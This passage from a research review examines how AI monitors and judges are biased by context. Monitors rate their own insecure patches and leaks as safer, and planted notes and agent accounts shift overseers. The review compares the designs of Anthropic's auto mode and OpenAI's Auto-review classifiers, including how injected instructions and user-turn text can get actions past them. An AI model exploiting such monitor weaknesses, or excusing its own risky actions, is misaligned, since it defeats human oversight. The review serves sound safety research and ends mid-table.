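The 10-point scale may be part of the reason, since a working patch that already scores 9 has little room to rise. Another possible reason is that a model that writes a failing patch has usually overlooked something, and the conversation still contains the reading of the problem that led to the error. A new conversation gives the model another chance to notice the mistake. A working patch has no mistake to find, so the two ratings should be closer. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to defend a course of action because they started it, but leave the mechanism open.

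### Approved patches and leaked documents

In one of the tests with insecure patches, a monitor was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared in one of the monitor's own earlier turns. The test contained only insecure code, so it shows an increase in misses but can't measure false alarms.

In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but across the computer-use tests they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

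Two features of the tests with clicks and screenshots could make the effect look larger or smaller than it is. The baseline asked about an action the model might take, while the other formats asked about one it had supposedly already taken, so the wording changed along with the position. The researchers also left out cases where the model denied taking the harmful action or substituted a safer one. In some of those cases, it might have rated the action as very risky.

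### Stated authorship and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the user's turn and varied only whether the patches were attributed to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings under the three versions were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Ratings of patches in the model's own turn fell well outside that range. Removing the author's name from a follow-up question would therefore probably do little, because the conversation still implies who wrote the patch.

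Stated authorship can matter in other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with arguments against their answers. Attributing the argument to the model's own earlier reasoning raised the share of changed answers for all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The label in that test applied to an argument for changing an answer, while Khullar and colleagues labelled the item under review.

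Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated the effect of position by placing the same error in either the user's turn or the model's. One error was as simple as stating that 1 + 1 is 3. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in model's turn) / P(right final answer | error in user's turn)

A value of 0% means the model recovers from an error equally often in the user's turn and in its own, and 100% means it never recovers from the error in its own turn. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without built-in reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's turn would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own.

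Tsui attributes this to training. In several widely used collections of training examples, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

The model had not made these errors itself, yet their position had a large effect. Khullar and colleagues mostly found little effect when another model had written the code. The results most likely differ because Tsui let the model continue its answer without asking it to check for errors, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. A model may not correct an error on its own even if it would do so when asked.

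Models can still miss their own mistakes in a new conversation. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented them in the user's turn. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of actions, often produced by other models or by people. Khullar and colleagues tested monitors on another model's patches, placed in the monitor's own turn. The AUROC was 0.99 whether the patches appeared in an earlier turn or the same turn, as good as in a new conversation. When they had each model judge every model's work, the inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model judged its own.

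A developer could therefore test the exact prompt format planned for deployment, find nothing wrong, and choose a cut-off that fails once the monitor rates its own work. Only an on-policy test, in which the model judges output it has just produced, would show the full problem, but fixed tests can show part of it. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, which the monitors had not generated, placing the action in the model's own turn still changed the ratings. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more or less had no consistent effect on the bias.

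The paper is inconsistent about which model was the monitor in the fixed and on-policy tests. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 for both, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. If the caption is right, the two sets of scores come from different monitors, which could explain some of the gap between them. The drop from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.89 in the same turn doesn't have this problem.

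### Two tests that found no clear effect

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had models write drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as an instruction to use only capital letters. A program confirmed that a small edit would fix the fault. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

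Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the authors did not detectably defend their drafts. But the comparison changed both the model and the conversation. Rejection rates in the new conversations ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on the author's model family, so much of the variation probably reflects how strict the other models were. The models were also told that a specific change was under consideration, while a monitor rating its own patch has to find the fault without that hint.

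*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviewing a text in the session that produced it with reviewing it in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% with a single review in the original session, a difference that was not significant.

This is weak evidence either way. Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because its records might not be genuine model output, and the two kinds of review were in different languages. The errors were also planted, so a reviewer in the original session had no mistaken reasoning of its own to repeat.

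### A model's preference for its own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to choose its own answer over another model's. People easily confuse it with self-attribution bias, but self-preference involves two different answers, and the judge's own may really be better. Even when a judge chooses its own wrong answer, the question may have been too hard for it to recognise the right one.

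Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let s(A, B) be the probability that the judge prefers A to B. The corrected measure is then

self-preference = s(own wrong answer, better answer) − s(other model's wrong answer, better answer)

Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own answers on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. It chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B was just bad at judging these questions. It chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it chose other models'.

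The researchers applied the correction to four earlier experimental designs, covering 37,448 queries. Only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant, and the measured preference fell by 89.6% on average. That average overstates how much of a typical finding was spurious, because it includes judges whose measured preference became negative. After the correction, for example, GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior news summaries to its own inferior ones by 17.8 points.

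The correction doesn't weaken Khullar and colleagues' result. They compared ratings of the same patch in different positions, so it was equally hard to judge each time.

### Detailed accounts that lead to more rejection

A separate overseer has no earlier turns of its own, but it may read the agent's account of its own work. Chen and colleagues tested how such accounts affect audits of restaurant recommendations. Five models judged 19 tasks, each with one correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement. The overseer saw either no account, a four-step summary, a seven-step account that covered each requirement, or an eight-step account that also claimed to have double-checked one requirement. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong.

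The evidence always included a review that revealed the error. These are the results across all five overseers when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described:

| Agent's account | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four steps | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Seven steps | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
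| Eight steps, with claimed double-check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues' results did not support their first hypothesis, that more elaborate accounts would make overseers miss errors and so lower their d′. When overseers caught an error, they correctly named the broken requirement 98% of the time. The results did support the hypothesis that longer accounts would shift overseers' threshold toward rejection. Each step up in detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44.

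The evidence about d′ is weaker than the evidence about c, because overseers caught nearly every error under all four conditions. If d′ had fallen from 2.4 to 2.2 with the longer accounts, we would expect only about two misses in 285 judgments, which could easily go unnoticed. The experiment also did not test errors that the available evidence doesn't reveal, where a false claim of verification might do more damage.

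Adding the restaurant's name to each review greatly reduced false rejections:

| Overseer | Unlabelled reviews, no account | Unlabelled, eight steps | Labelled reviews, no account | Labelled, eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The two Claude Opus models changed much less. Their false rejections rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% with unlabelled reviews, but did not rise significantly with labelled ones. This fits the hypothesis that overseers differ, but five models are too few to show why, especially since the two stable ones come from the same company.

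Chen and colleagues also predicted that missing labels would explain much of the threshold shift. They count this as supported, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Labels cut false rejections even when there was no account, so they fixed a problem the account had not caused. The longest account still added 25 to 40 points for these three overseers with labels, compared with 21 to 38 without labels. The remaining hypothesis, that accounts would increase false rejections even with labelled reviews, clearly held.

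The overseers' stated reasons show a similar division. With unlabelled reviews, about 60% of the reasons they gave for false rejections were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared once the reviews had labels. In about half of the remaining rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. The instructions told overseers to verify claims against the evidence, so some of this strictness may come from following the instructions. The more claims an account makes, the more such an overseer can find unconfirmed.

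If half of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, giving the overseer the seven-step account instead of none would avoid about 7 misses and add about 105 false rejections. The longer account would be worthwhile only if a miss were about fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection. In the worst case, the overseer's confidence would not help distinguish correct rejections from wrong ones. Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

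### Plausible explanations that lead to more acceptance

Explanations had the opposite effect on judges of answers about images. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges a medical image, chart or other picture with a question and a proposed answer. They kept the answer fixed and added an ordinary explanation supporting it:

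| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made the judges accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Cai and colleagues define c in terms of accepting answers. Treating rejection as a flag reverses the sign, so c rose by 0.39 with a plain justification and 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning. Average d′ did not clearly change. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect on average than plain ones.

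Even without an explanation, the judges were poor at this task, with average rates that give a d′ of only about 0.5. They may have relied on the text because they couldn't judge the answers from the image. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found a similar effect on weak text-only judges. Qwen3-8B approved 57.8% of answers to one set of factual questions, although only 23.2% were correct, and it approved even more when it saw the reasoning behind them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that altering only the reasoning traces of web agents raised judges' rate of false approvals by up to 90%.

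Two differences could explain why the restaurant overseers became stricter. The overseers could find every error in the text they were given, and they caught nearly all the errors without an account, so an account could gain little leniency. In its accounts, the agent also mostly claimed to have checked something and gave few reasons why the recommendation was right. Cai and colleagues' controls suggest that the content of an explanation matters. Generic text that looked like an explanation but had no information about the answer moved judges slightly toward rejection, and an explanation written for a different question made all 14 judges stricter. Nobody has varied both the judge's ability to check an answer and the content of the explanation in the same experiment.

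### Accounts of coding work

A coding agent's own summary may have little effect on judges. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, randomly varied whether judges of SWE-bench patches saw the agent's final message. The message had no detectable average effect on any of the three judges, though Li had expected it to make them accept more failed patches.

More extensive records can make a reviewer stricter. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested six reviewers on patches that GPT-5.4 had written. On a small development set, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of defects when it saw only the patch, and it rejected almost no good patches. The researchers then gave it an organised summary of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions, without checking whether its points were true. With the summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defects but also rejected 86% of good patches.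 It may have become stricter because the summary was partly a list of things that could be wrong with the patch.

GPT-4.1's low hit rate when it saw only the patch also suggests that the near-perfect ratings in Khullar and colleagues' baseline may not carry over to other models and patches. For each of the six reviewers, some other input gave a better balance between catching defects and accepting good patches than the complete record of the agent's work did.

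On 122 further patches, GPT-4.1 with the unchecked summary caught 69% of defects and rejected 62% of good patches, a d′ of only about 0.2. When it was also given the results of the benchmark's official tests, it judged all 122 correctly. A reviewer would not normally have those tests, so Guo and colleagues had a model write new ones and kept only those that failed on the original code. A patch that still failed such a test was defective 82% of the time, but a patch that passed was good only 30% of the time.

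## Whether warnings and more reasoning help

A company may want to keep an earlier score or a tool's notes in the prompt because other parts of the system use them. The easiest fix is then to change the instructions, either by warning the judge to ignore this context or by making it reason before it gives a verdict.

### One summary under three prompts

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a warning or step-by-step reasoning would counter the effect of revision metadata, which had lowered judges' scores. GPT-4.1 scored one fixed summary under three prompts. One required it to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. Another told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. For each prompt, they made 100 calls without the metadata and 100 with each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

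| Prompt | Average score without metadata | Average score with metadata | Shift | Change in new score per point of prior score | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 | 515 |
| Step-by-step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 | 606 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 546 |

Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the shift. It stayed about the same with the warning and grew by nearly half with reasoning. The shift grew because reasoning raised the average score by 0.21 over the standard prompt on calls without metadata, but left it almost unchanged on calls with metadata.

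### A flat response can hide a large shift

With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered. A developer who checked only that would conclude that the warning had worked. To see why it hadn't, write the new score as

new score = s₀ + β + γ(a − 2.475)

Here s₀ is the score without metadata, a is the prior score, and 2.475 is the average of the four prior scores. The slope γ measures how strongly the new score follows the prior one, and β is the average shift. Because γ comes from comparing primed prompts with one another, it can't reflect an effect they all share. The warning brought γ close to zero but left β at −0.457.

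Under the standard prompt, this line gives a drop of about 0.82 points after a prior score of 1.0, but only 0.05 after 3.9. With the warning, the drops are about 0.45 and 0.47. The warning made the drop nearly constant, shrinking it when the earlier draft had failed badly but enlarging it when that draft had just missed the pass mark of 4.0.

### Why each remedy needs its own neutral baseline

The warning also raised the score when there was no metadata to disregard, from 4.245 to 4.500. With the warning, the judge scored the summary about 0.46 lower when it was presented as a revision (4.043) than as a first draft (4.500). Measuring priming under a remedy requires using the remedy in both conditions. Comparing the warned judge's score with metadata to the standard judge's score without it gives a drop of only 0.20, which falsely suggests that the warning halved the bias.

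The same three prompts, tried on the 222 compliance messages that the older classifier had got wrong and the 219 it had got right, make the point more sharply. The last column, which combines the two groups, follows from the published rates:

| Prompt | Correct on the 222: no label → wrong label | Correct on the 219: no label → wrong label | Correct on all 441: no label → wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
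| Standard | 21.62% → 11.26% | 76.26% → 68.49% | 48.8% → 39.7% |
| Step-by-step | 36.94% → 22.52% | 68.04% → 62.56% | 52.4% → 42.4% |
| Warning | 29.73% → 22.52% | 74.43% → 74.43% | 51.9% → 48.3% |

On the 219 messages, step-by-step reasoning with no label did about as badly as the standard prompt with a wrong one. Scores fell from 76.26% with the standard prompt and no label to 62.56% with reasoning and a wrong label. Comparing only those two scores would overstate the label's effect, because 8.2 of the 13.7 points lost came from the reasoning prompt. The wrong label lowered the reasoning judge's score by 5.5 points and the standard judge's by 7.8, a difference that could easily be chance.

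But on the other 222 messages, reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 15 points, and accuracy over all 441 rose slightly. An older model had already judged the 219 messages correctly, so a prompt that makes GPT-4.1 disagree with that model more often will tend to lower accuracy on those and raise it on the 222.

The warning removed the estimated accuracy loss on the 219 messages (95% interval −5.0 to +4.6 points), a significant improvement on the standard prompt. It removed only part of the loss on the other 222, where accuracy still fell by 7 points. Over all 441 messages, it cut the loss from 9.1 points to 3.6.

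The warning may stop GPT-4.1 from following the content of an earlier verdict but not from marking down anything presented as a revision, which would explain the results for both scores and labels. An old label does harm by naming a particular wrong answer, and a revision notice alone hardly changed the judge's corrections. Scores, however, can fall just because the metadata is present. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the difference between results on one summary and on 441 messages could have many other causes.

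### Longer reasoning

Developers can often set how long many newer models reason before answering. Khullar and colleagues found that longer reasoning had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4's leniency toward patches in its own turns, though it weakened the bias in some cases. They suggest that in those cases the interaction becomes less like a model judging output it has just produced. They conclude that too little deliberation isn't the cause of the bias, but the evidence for this comes from one model and one task, rating the risk of insecure patches.

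The researchers repeated their test of Wikipedia passages with gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort instead of low. The share of verdicts that the passages changed fell by only about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. When the passages changed a verdict on a harmful request, the change was less often a new miss than at low effort, but the passages still raised the miss rate. The researchers left out the smaller gpt-oss-20b because it often used up its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. A filter that fails that often would need a rule for handling requests it didn't judge.

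Reasoning can also move the threshold without any priming. Liu and Gao tested the same model with reasoning off (DeepSeek Chat) and on (DeepSeek Flash). With no tool notes, reasoning raised the share of vulnerable functions flagged from 45% to 78%, but the published rates imply that it also raised the share of patched functions flagged from about 27% to about 60%. The model's ability to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones (d′) therefore stayed at roughly 0.5, while its threshold for flagging (c) fell from about +0.4 to −0.5.

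This makes it harder to explain why false assurances reduced detection only when reasoning was off. Reasoning may have led the model to check the assurances, or it may have made the model flag so much code that an assurance rarely changed the verdict. Reasoning didn't seem to protect the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro from false assurances.

### Instructions to check or ignore the context

Liu and Gao tried several ways of making DeepSeek Chat more critical of its notes. The most successful was changing "holds here" to "to verify: the tool reports", so that an assurance read as a claim to check. On the 83 vulnerable functions with false assurances, this raised detection from 64% to 82%. The model caught 16 flaws it had previously missed and missed one it had previously caught. Telling the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised detection by 11 percentage points, but this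 was not statistically significant after correction for the number of strategies tested.

Printing the text of each cited line beside the note had no effect on detection. For the invented function with the missing check, the prompt would show the claim that line 3 checks for a negative position next to the actual text of line 3, `return -1;`. The model apparently didn't use this contradiction unless told to check.

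The 18-point gain from rewording did not replicate. When Liu and Gao tested the new wording on 66 vulnerable functions from a separate set, detection rose only from 38% to 45%. The model caught ten flaws it had missed with the old wording but missed five it had caught, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

Liu and Gao attribute the failure partly to selection. They had picked the best of four strategies using the same functions they used to measure its effect. When several estimates are noisy, the largest is likely to be inflated by chance. The first result had a p-value of 0.001 after correction for multiple tests, but that correction only reduces the risk of finding an effect where none exists. It does not correct an inflated estimate of the effect's size.

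The 18-point gain in the earlier test was already suspiciously large. The false assurances had reduced flagging by 11 points relative to true notes, so wording that only made the model ignore them should have gained back about 11. The larger gain suggests that luck had helped or that the new wording also made the model flag more code for other reasons. But with only 15 changed verdicts, the new test doesn't show that the wording is useless. Its data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 19.

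Telling a model to check notes can make its judgments less accurate. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions, DeepSeek Chat judged both versions correctly in 11 pairs when the prompt just included true notes, but in only five or six when the prompt presented them as a checklist to work through. The score fell because the model called more functions safe after finishing the checklist.

She and colleagues took the opposite approach and told safety filters to ignore any retrieved documents. Three of the five filters then changed fewer verdicts on requests, and all five changed fewer on answers. But for four of the five filters, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were for the worse. Suppose a filter used to change 10% of its verdicts on harmful requests, 70% of them into misses, and now changes 8%, 90% of them into misses. New misses would rise from 7.0% to 7.2% of harmful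 requests, even though the filter changed fewer verdicts.

Shahriar and colleagues tested prompt-based defences against forged pull-request details. The forged details still had large effects on the open-weight models, and the defences backfired on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Gaming the Judge* found that prompt-based defences reduced wrongful approvals by judges of web agents but also made the judges reject more genuine successes, which suggests that the judges became stricter rather than better at telling success from failure.

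### A scored example as a reference point

Some developers deliberately show the judge a scored answer to a different question, which *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* calls calibration context. The study tested this on 1,753 questions, each with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and was counted as right only if the good answer scored higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 also produced the scores for the example answers.

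| Reference example | Correct with one call per answer | Correct with eight calls averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The examples added about one or two points with one call, and each figure is uncertain by about two points either way. They added nothing when eight calls were averaged, because averaging already removes most of the random variation that a reference example could reduce. Eight calls cost 5.0 times as much as one standard call, and adding a bad example raised that to 5.6 times. Adding a single sentence about what to look for in each type of question was a better use of money. It gained 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 with eight, and the eight calls cost 5.3 times as much as one standard call.

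These results provide little evidence about monitors with a fixed cut-off. All four answers to a question came with the same reference example. If the example made the judge score every answer one point lower, the ranking and the measured accuracy would stay the same, but a monitor that rejects anything below 7 would reject more answers. The study also had no misleading context, so it doesn't show whether a reference example protects a judge from priming. Averaging scores across calls probably wouldn't protect against priming, because priming that lowers the score on every call also lowers the average.

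### Which models and tasks the tests cover

| Remedy | Context left in the prompt | Judges | Items judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, step-by-step reasoning | Earlier score or label | GPT-4.1 | One summary and 441 compliance messages |
| Larger reasoning budget | The model's own turn | Claude Sonnet 4 | Insecure patches |
| High reasoning effort | Wikipedia passages | gpt-oss-120b | Requests and answers |
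| Instruction to ignore documents | Wikipedia passages | Five safety filters | Requests and answers |
| Reworded notes, quoting code | False assurances | DeepSeek Chat | C and C++ functions |
| Scored example | None that misleads | GPT-5.4 models | Answers to general questions |

Almost every row uses a different kind of context, judge and task, so when one remedy does better than another, we can't tell which of these made the difference. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the warning given to GPT-4.1, which helped with labels but not with scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore don't recommend any of their prompts for general use. Models newer than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 may also respond differently to warnings and longer reasoning.

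## Designs that keep priming context away from the monitor

Warnings to ignore context have a mixed record, and they leave the context where the monitor can read it. A developer can instead change what the monitor receives. The main ways to do so, from the simplest to the most elaborate, are:

| Design | What changes | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete irrelevant fields | The monitor gets no attempt number, old score or author's name | Little, if the field really is irrelevant |
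| Judge in a new conversation | The monitor gets none of its own earlier turns | Facts established earlier in the conversation |
| Withhold the agent's prose | The monitor gets the agent's actions without its account of them | Reasons for the action, and any admission of bad intent |
| Check claims separately | Claims reach the monitor with the result of a check | An extra call |
| Reveal context after a first verdict | The monitor judges the item alone, then reconsiders | An extra call, and a first verdict that may act as an anchor |

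Deleting a field works well when it has no bearing on the item being judged, as with a notice about what a low score will cause. Deletion is riskier when the field is sometimes informative. Liu and Gao removed every assurance from the tool notes that DeepSeek Chat read. Detection did not improve where the assurances had been false, and it fell by 10 percentage points where they had been true.

Khullar and colleagues found that monitors were worse at telling good work from bad when they rated their own work in the same conversation that produced it. Using a new conversation avoids this problem, but it can make an action look more legitimate than it is. When a coding agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the first agent's instruction arrives in the new conversation as a user message, so the task looks as if a person had authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*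 describes one check at the handoff, while the instruction is still recognisable as the agent's own choice, and another when the results come back.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic laboratories have a similar problem. An examiner who compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's often knows other things about the case. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, then looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments. Some of those changes presumably had nothing to do with the new context, as with a judge's flip rate, but the wider evidence is substantial. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found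 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

Context can also change an examiner's threshold for declaring a match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives the example of an examiner who sees photographs of mutilated victims and then declares a match on weaker evidence. Some laboratories therefore withhold information that the task doesn't require. Critics of this practice argue that context makes decisions more accurate, but the article cites Bill Thompson, who modelled the whole decision process and found that when irrelevant information lowers the threshold, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

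Examiners need some potentially biasing context, since they have to see the suspect's print at some point. In *linear sequential unmasking*, the examiner studies the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's, so that the suspect's print doesn't suggest which features to find. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in that case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that also orders the remaining information, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

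The experiments with confessions and alibis show why examiners might need such a procedure, but they don't measure how well it works. An AI version could be stricter in one respect, because a new call to a model has no memory of context that the developer has left out. But if the first verdict stays in the prompt at the second step, the model may stick to it, as it may with any earlier verdict.

Liu and Gao tried this order on 237 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. DeepSeek Chat audited each function without notes, then reconsidered its verdict with them. Under false assurances, detection rose by only about 5 points. With true notes, accuracy also rose by 5 points (p = 0.023), whereas no other way of presenting true notes had measurably helped. Judging first seems to have helped the model use true notes more than resist false ones.

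### What auto mode's classifier reads

Anthropic's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, is the best-documented system that withholds an agent's prose. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests, so the prompts were a weak check. In auto mode, Claude Code handles a proposed action as follows:

1. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions covered by the user's own narrow permission rules.
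2. It allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, which at launch ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but strips the agent's messages, the descriptions attached to its tool calls and everything the tools returned. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved the action.

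The design removes tool outputs from the classifier's input because attackers can plant instructions in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". Without reading the file, the classifier can still block the action because the agent is sending passwords to an outside address and the user didn't request it. The agent still reads the file, so a separate probe scans tool outputs and adds a warning when one looks like an attack.

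Anthropic compared this choice of inputs with two others. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on a test set of *overeager* actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the classifier to less of the agent's framing. The comparison can't separate these two explanations because the longer version added both length and framing.

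The classifier had the fewest misses when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. It could have been applying a lower threshold for blocking, or it could have been worse at telling which actions to block, since a requested deletion and an unrequested one look identical without the request. Anthropic published no figures for this comparison, so it is impossible to tell which.

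### An instruction that sets the threshold on purpose

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. These are Anthropic's published error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
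|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage flags about 93 of every 100 overeager actions, and the second stage then releases about 10 of those 93. The second stage also releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flagged. Combining the first two columns gives a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of −0.07 for the first stage, and a d′ of about 3.6 and a c of +0.85 for the full system. The second stage's careful reasoning therefore raises the threshold (c) substantially and may also improve discrimination (d′).

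These estimates are rough because the harmful and harmless actions came from different collections. The 17% is also based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The instruction to err towards blocking is a form of framing, much like the sentences about delays and breaches that moved code reviewers' thresholds. Here, though, Anthropic chose which way to shift the threshold, measured both kinds of error and added a second stage to remove most of the false alarms. The remaining false alarms also do little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

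### When a user's message looks like consent

Even with the agent's prose removed, the user's messages could still mislead the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. In one case, the agent overwrote the code's shared history after the user asked it to clean up a pull request. In another, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

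Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also cannot simply delete the user's messages, because they define what the agent is allowed to do.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, tested auto mode by putting the instruction to make a particular call in the user's message. Auto mode allowed every call tested. This is partly intended, since users may authorise risky actions, but it also gives an attacker who can get text into the user's turn a way past the classifier. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier is supposed to refuse even when the user asks for them.

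### Auto mode and human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's requests. Partway through, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what behavior the study was measuring.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
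|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. The 800-to-6 split is very unlikely to be due to chance. The testers also became less careful as they worked, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

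The published results don't include how often the testers and auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. Auto mode's advantage could come partly from a lower threshold for blocking, although its low false alarm rate on real traffic makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gap. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so a careful engineer guarding a production database would presumably do better.

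Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

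### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and normally blocks network access. When Codex requests an action outside those limits, a separate reviewer approves or denies it.

OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action. It can also run read-only lookups, though it rarely does. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

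A reviewer that sees tool outputs can check where a file name or job number came from. But those outputs may contain planted instructions, and the agent's updates may be persuasive. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that red-teaming found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic's comparison favoured removing both the tool outputs and the agent's updates, but that result may not carry over to a different model with different instructions.

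OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says the reviewer can approve high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation.

The two companies' published results look comparable at first:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
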